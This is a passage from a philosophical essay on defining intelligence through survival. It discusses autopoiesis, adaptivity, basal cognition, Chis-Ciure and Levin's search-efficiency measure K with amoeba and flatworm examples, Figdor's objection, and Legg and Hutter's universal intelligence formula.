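Autopoietic theory also leaves out decisions. Maturana held that outside events only trigger changes in a system, while the system's own structure determines what the changes are. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote his example of a push-button machine. Pressing the button starts it, but whether it then washes or plays music depends on how it works inside. Maturana thought this was true of every physical system, so a cell has no special freedom to choose. A fully determined system can still make decisions in the survival definition's sense, so the two views conflict less than they may seem to. But on Maturana's view, the other responses the system could have given would presumably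 exist only in an observer's description.

Varela later changed his mind about purposes. In *Life after Kant*, published after his death, Weber and Varela (2002) call for a basic revision of the view that purposes in organisms are something the observer adds. They want to base real, natural purposes on autopoiesis itself.

### Di Paolo's repair

Di Paolo agreed that organisms have purposes, but in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) he argued that autopoiesis alone is not enough to produce them. It gives a cell only two conditions, existing and not existing. If nothing is better or worse for a cell while it is alive, it has no reason to treat a mild threat differently from a serious one, or to act before it is too late.

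He therefore added *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can, in at least some circumstances, regulate its own states or its relation to its surroundings. When it comes close enough to the limit of viability, it distinguishes changes taking it towards the limit from changes taking it away, and responds differently to the two. As a result, it slows or reverses the dangerous changes before they carry it over the limit.

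Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. It has 30 units when its sugar runs out, and it uses 2 a minute. If it does nothing, it dies after 10 minutes. A second cell is identical except that it can detect when its store is below 20 and falling. It reaches 20 after 5 minutes and stops growing, which cuts its use to half a unit a minute. That gives it another 20 minutes to drift or swim into sugar.

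After 9 minutes, the first cell has 12 units left and the second has 18. Both are still producing themselves, so autopoiesis alone doesn't distinguish them. If *d* is the distance from a cell's condition to the nearest edge of Ashby's viable region, autopoiesis requires only that *d* is greater than zero. Adaptivity also requires that when *d* is small, the cell's behavior depends on whether *d* is shrinking or growing. If the second cell finds sugar when it is down to 15 units, its store starts to rise and it can leave its emergency state, even though it would have stayed in that state at 15 units if its store were still falling.

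A third cell might start with 50 units. It would last 20 minutes, longer than the first cell, but it would be tough rather than adaptive because it detects nothing.

Enactivists say that an adaptive organism engages in *sense-making*: it responds to things according to what they mean for its own continuation. Thompson's example, quoted by Villalobos and Ward, is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sucrose is a molecule whether or not any bacteria exist, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. A chemist who analysed only the water therefore wouldn't find the significance it has for the bacterium.

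Adaptivity restores most of what the survival definition needed. It comes in degrees, because a cell can detect more dangers or detect them earlier. It also involves selection that helps to keep the system going. But Di Paolo's definition covers only systems near the limit, and the birds that hide food for later may be well fed when they do it. Their decision is one of the best they make for their own survival, and they make it long before there is any drift toward the limit to correct. Stretching "close enough to the limit" to include a winter that is months away would make nearly everything an animal does count as close to the limit.

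### Whether self-production is enough for cognition

Even people who worked with autopoiesis disagreed about whether it was enough for cognition. In a 2004 article, Paul Bourgine and John Stewart treated the two as separate properties, so a system could have one without the other. They called a system cognitive if what it senses triggers actions in a specific way that satisfies a viability constraint, and they proposed that a system that is both autopoietic and cognitive is alive.

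They also changed the definition of autopoiesis. In the new version, which Bourgine (2010) repeats in the course outline *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the network also "regulates the boundary conditions necessary for its ongoing existence". This makes some regulation part of autopoiesis itself, although Bourgine still considers autopoiesis insufficient to characterize life.

Michel Bitbol and Luisi replied in the same year with *Autopoiesis with or without Cognition*. They compared a microbe with a vesicle, a tiny bubble of fatty molecules. When chemists supply a precursor that turns into more of these molecules, the vesicle grows and divides. It makes its own boundary, which arguably makes it minimally autopoietic. But it has nothing like the microbe's metabolism, which takes in usable molecules and can sometimes change to handle a new one. Bitbol and Luisi counted ordinary uptake as the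 lowest level of cognition and this kind of change as a higher one. They concluded that life requires cognition and that the simplest autopoiesis isn't enough for either.

Both sides denied that self-production alone is enough, but Bitbol and Luisi treated life and cognition as inseparable, while Bourgine and Stewart allowed for cognition without life. In *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, Damiano and Luisi later included the connection in their definition of life, as self-production that is also "a process of cognitive coupling with the environment".

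García-Valdecasas (2021) makes a related objection. He argues that autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up the reaction that makes them, can have the defining features of autopoiesis although it isn't alive and has no purposes. If so, Weber and Varela need more than self-production to account for purposes in nature.

This is partly a disagreement about words. Papp (2016), in *The Significance of Life in Grounding Cognition*, points out that only some living things have a mind in the narrow, familiar sense of the word. The same is true of "cognition", and facts about vesicles won't settle how broadly to use that word. Bourgine and Stewart's definition is still useful here because it is nearly the same as the survival definition and doesn't mention self-production. Someone can therefore hold that intelligence is the ability to make decisions that sustain one's existence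 without also holding that only self-producing things can make such decisions.

### Villalobos and Ward's circle

Villalobos and Ward argue against inferring from how organisms are organized that things matter to them. They address Thompson's version of the inference, which starts from the fact that what a bacterium senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses next. Thompson borrows the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's point that nobody can say whether the sensing or the movement came first. An observer could just as well treat either one as the start.

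Villalobos and Ward accept this and use it against him. A circle, unlike an arrow, has no obvious starting point or target. The loop runs through the organism and the water around it, and no part of the loop is special in terms of its dynamics. So the loop can't be what makes the bacterium "directed" at the sugar. Villalobos and Ward suggest that people see the bacterium as directed because they are standing in the part of the loop that they call the environment. They compare this with a moving object, which approaches one observer and recedes from another.

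Selective responses occur even in things that nobody thinks have a point of view. Thompson can point out that the bacterium responds to sugar and ignores much else, but the water in a mug of tea also takes up material from the leaves and not from the bag, and a chair changes shape according to its owner's weight but not his hair colour. Villalobos and Ward likewise deny that a candle flame has a point of view, though it depends on oxygen to stay alight. They allow that a closed loop and selective responses might together give rise to purposes. But if neither does so alone, enactivists need to explain why the combination should.

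They acknowledge that enactivists may have other grounds for their view, and they mention adaptivity without assessing it. Adaptivity offers an obvious reply. A circle has no direction, but an adaptive cell can move towards or away from a limit beyond which it stops existing. Reversing the cell's responses, so that it grew faster whenever its energy fell, would make it die sooner, whereas calling movement the start of the loop and sensation the end would change nothing. So the direction towards or away from death isn't a convention in the way that the starting point of the loop is.

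I don't think this reply fully establishes that things can be good or bad for a cell. Falling apart and staying intact are both chemical processes, and a mechanism that detects falling energy shows only that the cell responds to falling energy. Critics can accept that a bacterium has such a mechanism and still doubt that death is bad for it.

*Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being* (Huffermann, 2025) takes the opposite view, that purposes are part of what living is and that every living system is cognitive in a basic sense.

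Much of this dispute does not affect the survival definition. An experimenter can disrupt a cell's responses to test whether they make it last longer, and the result is the same whether or not lasting longer is good for the cell. The dispute is a bigger problem for the argument that anything matters to an organism only because it needs to survive, since that argument depends on survival having real value for the organism.

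### Mules, viruses and spores

If living is already cognition, it matters which things are alive, and biologists don't agree on a definition of life. On the autopoietic definition, a thing is alive if it produces itself in the way a cell does. On a metabolic definition, it is alive if it takes in energy and uses it to build and maintain its own body. NASA's working definition is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Some things count as alive under one of these definitions but not another.

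| Case | Autopoietic | Metabolic | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | Alive | Alive | Not alive, if the test applies to individuals |
| Virus outside a cell | Not alive | Not alive | Evolves, but doesn't sustain itself |
| Dormant spore | Not alive while production has stopped | Not alive while metabolism has stopped | Unclear |
| Growing vesicle | Arguably alive | Not alive | Not alive without inherited variation |

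Mules are nearly always sterile, so a mule can't start an evolving lineage. A defender of NASA's definition of life can answer that only populations evolve, so a lone rabbit would fail the test too. The mule then counts as alive because it belongs to a larger living system, but this makes the definition a poor basis for judging the intelligence of individuals. Maturana avoided the problem by holding that reproduction and evolution are "not essential for the living organization".

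By contrast, a virus evolves quickly but relies on the cell it infects for the machinery that makes its parts. Whether it counts as alive hardly matters for the survival definition, because a virus particle outside a cell has few if any responses to select from, and so has little or no intelligence.

Bacterial spores are a harder case for defining life as self-production. When food runs short, some bacteria form a tough, dry spore in which metabolism almost stops, and which can start growing again years later. Maturana and Varela wrote that if the processes of production stop, the relations that define the system vanish. Taken strictly, this means the bacterium stops existing and then exists again. It seems more natural to count the spore as alive because it can resume growing, but then life is defined by the capacity for self-production rather than by self-production itself.

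The survival definition also gives an odd result when a bacterium forms a spore. Forming a spore is a response to the bacterium's own condition and may be the best decision it can make. But the bacterium then survives as a spore that makes almost no decisions and does very little except wait for signs of food.

Beer argued that firms, universities and countries are autopoietic because they keep their identity while their members and methods change. He accepted that this would make them alive. Maturana and Varela disagreed with each other about what their theory implied for societies, and they declined to discuss it further.

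### If there is no strict definition of life

The philosopher John Dupré thinks no definition will sort all these cases. In *The Meaning of ‘Life’* (2025), he doubts that any set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for being alive. One reason is that people disagree about what the definition should include. Another is that he sees living things as processes, which have to keep changing to persist. A sleeping dog, for example, would be dead if nothing were happening inside it.

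Processes often have vague boundaries. An egg becomes a caterpillar, a pupa and then a butterfly, and most people would call this one organism even though its form changes completely. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and a photosynthetic microbe, and in many lichens neither can live without the other. Dupré says whether this is one organism or many depends on why one is asking. An evolutionary biologist may want to follow the separate lineages, while a physiologist may care about how the whole lichen works.

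A definition broad enough to cover all of life is likely to be too abstract to be useful. Dupré's example is the physicist Sara Imari Walker's proposal to count, roughly, the steps it takes to assemble an object from smaller parts. On the version he discusses, a thing is alive if the number is above 15. Living things meet this threshold, but so does a smartphone. A high number may be good evidence that there is life somewhere nearby, but not that the object itself is alive.

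One could reply that a definition with vague edges can still be useful. Carnap's explication is meant for vague concepts, and a biologist may stipulate that spores are alive if this helps to state general laws. Dupré's stronger point is that it may not be worth knowing whether a borderline case is alive. Virologists already know a great deal about what viruses are like and what they do, and he asks what they would learn from deciding that viruses are alive. He thinks that people who met a strange creature from another planet would want to know whether it was conscious, sentient or intelligent, and that once they knew, they might not care whether it was alive.

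This is a problem for defining intelligence through life. If being alive were enough for intelligence, people would have to settle whether a spore is alive before they could say whether it is intelligent. Dupré thinks people can ask whether something is intelligent without first settling whether it is alive, and that the two aren't equivalent.

The survival definition can accept this, because it depends on existence and decisions and doesn't strictly need the word "life". It does need an account of when a system continues to be the same system. Autopoiesis provides one that works well for a caterpillar, whose organization can last while its structure changes. A lichen is more difficult. If the fungus survived a drought by a response that killed its partner, that response would count as intelligent only if the fungus could live alone, or if an observer had chosen to judge the fungus over a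 period too short for the loss to matter.

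## Basal cognition and the capacities that keep organisms alive

*Basal cognition* is a research programme that studies memory, decision-making and related capacities in organisms without nervous systems. Roughly, the idea is that biologists may be able to find out what a bacterium remembers, or how it makes decisions, without first settling whether it has a mind, just as virologists can find out what viruses do without deciding whether they are alive. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023), a review of research on slime moulds, gives a reason to expect these capacities in organisms without brains. They don't live in a safer or more stable world than animals do, so they stand to gain just as much from detecting and storing information about it.

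Maturana looked at how cells are organized and concluded that living is cognition. Researchers in basal cognition start instead from what organisms need to do and split cognition into capacities they can test one at a time.

### Lyon's definition and the toolkit

Pamela Lyon is one of the programme's main advocates. In *The cognitive cell* (2015), she started from the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition of cognition as the ways animals take in, process, keep and use information about their surroundings. The definition also works for microbes if "animals" is replaced with "organisms". But Lyon pointed out that such definitions emphasize the psychological parts of cognition, while many biologists have been more interested in what cognition does for an organism "in the business of staying alive".

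Her later definition, from *Of what is "minimal cognition" the half-baked version?* (2020), includes this purpose. Cognition consists of the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms an organism has for becoming familiar with its environment, valuing features of it and interacting with them productively, to meet "existential needs". The most basic of these are survival, growth and reproduction. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, call the definition "phyletically neutral", meaning that it doesn't favour any branch of the tree of life. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) also extends cognition to all organisms, but defines it as acquiring, transforming, storing and using information to regulate behaviour, whether or not the behaviour serves the organism's needs.

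Lyon and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing cognition*, described cognition as a toolkit of capacities that researchers can study more or less separately, such as sensing, memory, valence, learning, decision-making and communication. *Valence* means treating some things as good and others as bad, as when a cell moves towards sugar and away from a poison. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, also list anticipation and behaviour, and note that the toolkit is based on capacities that researchers had already observed in bacteria. Finding the toolkit in bacteria is therefore unsurprising, and tests on other organisms are more informative.

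The toolkit helps the survival definition because it lets an observer work out why an animal died. Suppose two antelopes die in the same drought. One never noticed that its usual pool was drying up, while the other noticed but couldn't remember where the river was. The outcome was the same, but an experimenter who had tested their senses and memory separately would know that they failed in different ways. Such tests can also detect a capacity that didn't help an animal survive, as when an antelope remembers the way to the river but finds it dry.

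However, the toolkit doesn't determine whether an organism with a good memory and poor senses is more intelligent than one with the reverse. Existential needs, as Lyon uses the term, also include reproduction, which goes beyond sustaining one's own existence. Most Pacific salmon die after spawning. The sense of smell that guides them back to the river where they hatched serves the existential need to reproduce, but it also contributes to their death.

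Most of these researchers write about cognition, not intelligence. Westerhoff, Brooks and colleagues (2014) apply the word "intelligence" to microbes in *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, but deliberately don't define it. They argue that if the defining features of intelligence didn't refer to humans or brains, all forms of life would have some or all of them, such as decision-making and anticipation. This depends on which features remain, because bacteria would lack some, such as mathematical ability, if they were included.

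They also explain why a cell's memory depends on its metabolism. At room temperature, a small molecule runs through all its possible shapes within about ten milliseconds, so its shape doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier. A large molecule such as a protein can stay much longer in a shape that depends on its past. To store information permanently in this way, a cell has to keep its molecules away from equilibrium, which takes a continuing supply of energy. Things that don't maintain themselves can also store information, as a book does for centuries without any metabolism.

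### Decisions without a brain

The survival definition depends heavily on the word "decision", which so far has meant only a selection that depends on the state of a system or its surroundings. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, give a fuller account that still doesn't require a brain. They distinguish two kinds of mechanism in a cell. *Production mechanisms* do things such as take in food, build proteins and move the cell. A cell doesn't have the energy or space to run them all at once, and some interfere with each other, so it also needs *control mechanisms*, which change how the production mechanisms work depending on conditions inside and outside the cell.

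On this account, a control mechanism makes a decision by measuring conditions, using the measurements to evaluate the available ways of operating, and selecting one. The evaluation needs a standard, which Bechtel and Bich call a *norm*. In a cell, the norm is the way the control mechanism is built, because this determines how it responds to each measurement. Bechtel and Bich think these norms ultimately come from self-maintenance, since the organism builds its control mechanisms and they help keep the organism alive.

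Cyanobacteria live by photosynthesis, which releases oxygen, but oxygen is toxic to the enzyme that some of them need to turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form. Some of these species carry out the two processes in different cells, and others at different times. When researchers kept bacteria of the genus *Oscillatoria* in a cycle of 16 hours of light and 8 hours of darkness, photosynthesis stopped and the nitrogen enzyme became more active just before the lights went out, so the bacteria couldn't have been reacting to the onset of darkness.

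Biologists have since worked out how this sort of clock runs in another species, *Synechococcus elongatus*. A protein called KaiC gains and loses phosphate groups at two sites, always in the same order, over about 24 hours. Neither site has a phosphate group in the early morning, and both do in the early evening. The state of KaiC affects, through other proteins, which of two large groups of genes the cell uses. When darkness stops photosynthesis, the resulting chemical changes reset the clock. In constant light, the bacteria and their descendants keep the rhythm for at least two weeks. In Bechtel and Bich's terms, the reset depends on a measurement, the structure of the proteins embodies the norm, and the change in gene use is the selection.

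This account also helps with the thermostat, a difficult case because it has two responses to select from. Bechtel and Bich's smallest example of a decision-maker, an enzyme with two binding sites, is hardly more complicated. When a molecule attaches to one site, the enzyme changes shape, which alters how fast the other site drives a reaction. The enzyme differs from a thermostat in where its norm comes from. The enzyme helps maintain the organism that builds it. People set a thermostat for their own comfort, and turning on the heating does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence.

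But the enzyme doesn't fit their own definition of decision-making very well. Like Lyon and colleagues, they require a system to integrate information from multiple sources, and an enzyme with one sensory site doesn't seem to do this. It would be more consistent to say that a cell makes a decision when several signals jointly determine what it does. This may not be common in bacteria. According to *Cell consciousness* (2024), a sceptical article, most of their sensory pathways operate independently, without any shared decision-making process.

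Bechtel and Bich wouldn't expect a single shared process. They argue that evolution adds control mechanisms one at a time, much as programmers patch code that mostly works, so an organism ends up with many controllers and none in overall charge. A cyanobacterium's clock, for example, affects which genes it uses, but so do nutrients and toxins. This is a plausible picture of a cell, but it makes "decision" a very broad term. A sleeping person's pancreas would be making decisions all night that help sustain the person's existence. Under the survival definition, those decisions would count as part of the person's intelligence. Damasio might well agree, since they are close to what he calls non-explicit intelligence.

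### Measuring intelligence as efficient search

Even if a bacterium makes decisions, we still need a way to measure how good they are. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a measure based on an idea from early artificial intelligence, that the task of intelligence is to avoid searching through an enormous number of possibilities.

They treat an organism as searching for a goal. To describe the search, one has to specify the possible states, the moves between them, which moves are impossible, what makes one state better than another, and how far ahead the organism looks. One then estimates how much it would cost to reach the goal by moving at random under the same limits. The measure, *K*, compares this with the organism's own cost:

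$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

Each move uses up some resource, such as time or energy. Here τ_blind is the average amount the random search uses to reach the goal, and τ_agent is the average amount the organism uses. If *K* is 0, the organism does no better than chance. If *K* is 1, it uses a tenth as much as the random search, and if *K* is 2, a hundredth. If *K* is negative, it does worse than chance.

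The first example is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. It has to cover 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. With nothing to follow, these amoebae wander at random, with a diffusion coefficient *D* of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. A random walk covers a distance *L* in a time of roughly *L*²/*D*, so the trip would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds. The midpoint, 17,500 seconds, is nearly five hours. An amoeba that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds, which is about 175 times faster, so *K* is about 2.2.

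The exact figure is debatable. Another common formula for a random walk gives half the time, which lowers *K* by 0.3. The 100 seconds also looks too short. Chis-Ciure and Levin write in the same paper that the amoeba pushes out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If each protrusion moved the cell forward by its full length, 100 micrometres would take 500 seconds, and *K* would be about 1.5. The amoeba would still be 35 times faster than chance, so neither correction matters much.

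The distance to the goal matters more, because the time a random walk takes grows with the square of the distance, while the time a directed crawl takes grows only in proportion to it.

| Distance | Random walk | Directed crawl | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | 175 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.2 |
| 100 micrometres | 17,500 seconds | 100 seconds | 2.2 |
| 1,000 micrometres | 1,750,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 3.2 |

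The same amoeba's *K* rises by one each time the goal is ten times further away, provided that the amoeba can still detect the chemical. So *K* doesn't correct for the task's difficulty in this case, although Chis-Ciure and Levin claim that it does so automatically. *K* would still be a reasonable way to compare two amoebae over the same distance.

### The flatworm's very high score

A second example is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. In a 2019 experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues, barium chloride destroyed the heads of about 83% of the worms within three days. The worms stayed in the barium and by day 37 had grown complete new heads that could tolerate it. Flatworms don't normally encounter barium in this way, so they probably had no ready-made response to it. Worms that spent 30 days in fresh water lost the tolerance, so it wasn't a permanent genetic change.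 In the new heads, about 2,700 of the 138,026 gene sequences examined had become clearly more or less active.

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate how long it would take to find such a solution at random. They assume that the worm has to change the activity of ten of the 2,700 genes, and that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes, so trying every combination once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm's 37 days are about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which makes *K* about 21.

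They call these assumptions conservative, and in one respect they are, because a random search wouldn't be restricted to the 2,700 genes that changed. But they also assume that the search has to cover the whole space. If a million of the combinations worked, a random search would find one about a million times sooner, and the score would fall to about 15. Changing the number of genes has an even larger effect. Only the number of genes varies in the scores below.

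| Genes that must change | Genes to choose from | Working combinations | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,700 | 1 | 21 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 1 million | 15 |
| 5 | 2,700 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 138,026 | 1 | 38 |

If changing two genes were enough, the worm would do barely better than chance. The experiment doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. Blocking one type of ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles through the cell membrane, removes the tolerance. This suggests that at least one of the genes involved is necessary, but it doesn't show how many others are.

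Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that *K* is only as good as the random search used for comparison, and they think it's a virtue that the measure requires people to state their assumptions. That's fair, but it means the flatworm's 21 and the amoeba's 2.2 aren't really comparable. Most of the difference comes from the huge number of ways to choose ten genes, not from anything anyone has seen a flatworm do. It's also unclear how much of the searching the worm did itself. If flatworms inherit a general response to damaged ion channels, natural selection may have done most of the searching long ago.

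### Whether efficient search keeps an organism alive

*K* doesn't have to involve survival. The goal is part of the description of the problem, so *K* can be calculated for a chess program as well as for an amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin suggest that for living things, the standard of better and worse will often be a proxy for fitness, such as how close the organism is to a healthy internal state. But whoever calculates *K* has to choose the goal, and Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that claims about cognition are relative to an observer. This is awkward for anyone who favors the survival definition because its goal isn't assigned by an observer. They would have to choose survival as the goal before calculating *K*.

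Even then, *K* measures how efficiently an organism reaches its goal, not its chance of surviving. Suppose an amoeba will starve unless it reaches food within an hour (3,600 seconds), and a random walk would take 17,500 seconds. An amoeba that takes 3,500 seconds scores 0.70 and lives, while one that takes 3,700 seconds scores 0.67 and dies. A third that takes 350 seconds scores 1.70, but both it and the first survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test suits the survival definition better because it compares how well systems maintain themselves with and without their information about their surroundings.

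*Dictyostelium* shows the gap between *K* and survival even more clearly. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the amoeba as heading for a patch of food, but in nature cyclic AMP is mainly a signal between starving amoebae. They follow it towards each other and gather into a single body. About a fifth of them then die to form a stalk, which holds up the rest as spores. An amoeba that ends up in the stalk may have followed the signal with a *K* above 2. Following it may still have been the best thing to do, since most amoebae become spores, but *K* would have been the same if they had all died.

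### Figdor's objection

Both *K* and the toolkit can apply to organisms that have almost nothing in common. The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks this is a problem. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (2022), she objects to the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions", by which she means crediting organisms with an ability because of what they do, without regard to their ancestry.

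Biologists who compare species consider a part's evolutionary history as well as what it does. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk look different, but biologists treat them as the same part because they share an evolutionary history. Figdor calls a part or trait in this sense a *character*. The eyes of flies and mammals are different characters, even though related genes help to build them.

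Figdor wants cognitive scientists to compare abilities in the same way. Lyon and colleagues define decision-making as the ability to combine information from multiple sources and act, typically to further a goal. Anything that behaves the right way can meet this definition, whatever it is made of. But behaviour evolves with the bodies that produce it. If a bacterium and a person have the same basic ability, it must have stayed the same while cells acquired nuclei, joined into larger bodies and eventually formed brains. Figdor finds this implausible, though she isn't trying to refute basal cognition. She thinks its supporters need evidence for such abilities, and that the main alternative is to start with the better-understood abilities of animals and work backwards.

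Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that their measure takes account of each organism's physical details, such as how its cells move and how much energy they use. This doesn't really answer her, because two organisms having the same *K* on the same task wouldn't show whether they had inherited the ability from a common ancestor.

The survival definition can avoid much of the objection. Birds and insects evolved wings separately, but both can fly, and one can compare how far they fly without knowing their ancestry. If "intelligence" is a word like "flight", it can apply to unrelated abilities, but biologists can then infer less from it. Someone who studies how one mammal's canine teeth develop can expect to find something similar in another mammal, but someone who studies a dragonfly's wing will learn little about the bones and feathers of a bird's. By Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, a definition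 that groups unrelated abilities has to make up for this in some other way.

In a later paper, *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (2024), Figdor distinguishes human, cybernetic and evolutionary ways of thinking about cognition. She considers each a basis for valid research and leaves open how they are related. The survival definition draws heavily on the cybernetic approach, through Ashby. Basal cognition also uses cybernetic models, but it is more vulnerable to her objection because it makes claims about evolution as well.

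### Comparing lineages instead of defining cognition

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims are more sympathetic to basal cognition than Figdor, but they also want its researchers to pay more attention to ancestry. They doubt it will help to define cognition first and then sort organisms by the definition. They compare this to fighting the hydra, because each answer leads to more questions of the same kind.

Their model is the study of how development evolved. Biologists have never agreed on what "development" means, but they have made progress anyway. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that it was "quite futile" to look for shared genes except in very close relatives. In the 1980s, researchers found that very different animals use related genes, called *Hox* genes, to lay out their bodies from front to back. This raised the question of why a crab and a mole look so different if they share so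 many of the genes that build them.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims expect something similar in basal cognition. Bacteria in a biofilm (a community of cells that stick together) signal to each other through potassium channels, as neurons do, and in both cases the signals are involved in memory. But this doesn't explain why the two kinds of memory differ, which they think is as important as what the two have in common.

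A shared ability needn't come from a shared ancestor. Leaves seem to have evolved several times, and memory or anticipation could have too. In a double journal issue on basal cognition, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims found only one article with a section on this possibility, and it was about nervous systems. They also warn against treating simple organisms as stand-ins for ancient ones, because lineages can lose traits. For example, single-celled choanoflagellates are the closest living relatives of animals, but they seem to have lost genes for sticking cells together that a more distant single-celled relative still has.

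Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims disagree with Figdor about how much it matters that models of basal cognition leave out ancestry. They argue that a model of how a cell controls its behaviour is meant to simplify, and that other biologists can work out the family tree with other methods. This seems right as a defence of the models, but it doesn't justify the claim that all organisms inherited the same toolkit, which they agree needs much better evidence.

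Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims also see a drawback in deciding in advance that every organism is cognitive. The origin of cognition would then be the same as the origin of life, and everything later would only elaborate on it. The survival definition has nearly the same effect, because the earliest cells presumably made some decisions that helped keep them alive. Asking when intelligence began would mostly mean asking when life began. But Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims accept working definitions that researchers can change as they learn more. A graded survival definition could be one of these, and biologists could use it to study which lineages gained or lost the ability to survive a particular danger by responding to it.

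## Intelligence as flexible pursuit of any goal

Chis-Ciure and Levin's *K* applies to a chess program as well as to an amoeba, because whoever calculates it chooses the goal. The main rival to the survival definition also allows any goal, and it counts a system as intelligent if it is good at reaching goals in general. Staying alive is only one of the goals the system might have.

The best-known version comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They collected definitions of intelligence and kept finding the same ideas: an agent (anything that takes in information and acts) that interacts with its surroundings, success at some goal, and the ability to adapt to different goals and surroundings. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they combined these into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

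The definition requires a "wide range" in order to exclude specialists. If someone had changed the rules of chess, the champion Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have been useless until people reworked it.

### How the formula works

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent then sends back an action. The agent needs the reward to find out what the goal is. Building in one goal would limit the agent to that goal, and explaining a task in words doesn't work well even with a dog, but a trainer can teach a dog a trick with well-timed treats.

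Their example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, guessing one head wins half the time, while guessing none and guessing two each win a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The formula adds up how well an agent does in every such environment:

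$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- *π* is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action given everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, described by how likely each observation and reward is given everything that has happened so far.
- *V* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, averaged over all the ways their interaction could go.
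- *E* is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. It has nothing to do with Chis-Ciure and Levin's *K*.
- *Υ*, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−*K*) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. If there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, a specialist that earned the full reward in the 5-bit environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.03. A generalist that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.20. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank a very basic learner, which only keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action,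 above Deep Blue. Under the survival definition, presumably neither would have any intelligence, since neither sustains its existence through its decisions.

Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify theirs with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on *Υ*.

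*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who defines intelligence by survival also has a reason to reject it. An antelope's decisions have to work in places with lions and droughts, and the length of the shortest program that describes those places doesn't matter to its survival. Weighting each danger by how often the animal is likely to meet it seems more relevant, though the score then depends on the habitat.

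Nobody can calculate *Υ* exactly, because no program can work out *K(μ)* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that one can only approximate the true value, so turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this. They thought a definition should capture the concept as cleanly as possible, and that finding good tests is a separate job.

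### Survival as a special case

To turn survival into one of these environments, one can reward an agent at each step for still being alive. Because the total reward can't exceed 1, the rewards can't all be the same size if the game goes on for ever. One solution is to halve them each time, so that the agent gets 1/2 for surviving the first step, 1/4 for the second, and so on. The expected reward is then

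$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}\,\Pr(\text{alive at step } k)$$

The survival definition is roughly *Υ* with all the weight given to environments like this. But there are many ways of rewarding survival, and they can rank the same animals differently. The table below compares three of these ways for two new animals and two of the foragers from the earlier example, which chose between safe and risky food.

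| Animal | Rewards that halve each night | Equal rewards for ten nights | One reward, for surviving the tenth night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager that chooses by need (75% chance each night) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Forager that always picks the safe food (50% each night) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Animal with a 90% chance each night | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Animal with a 60% chance on the first night and no danger afterwards | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

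The forager that chooses by need always scores higher than the one that doesn't. But the animal with a 90% chance of surviving each night scores well ahead if the rewards halve each night, and well behind if only the tenth night counts. Neither the formula nor the survival definition specifies the period to use, but the formula requires a choice.

*Υ* gives survival no special weight. For every environment that rewards an agent for being alive, there is another of about the same complexity that rewards it for being dead, and an agent that always protected itself would do badly there. Still, staying alive is useful for most goals, as it is for a fox that wants to catch mice.

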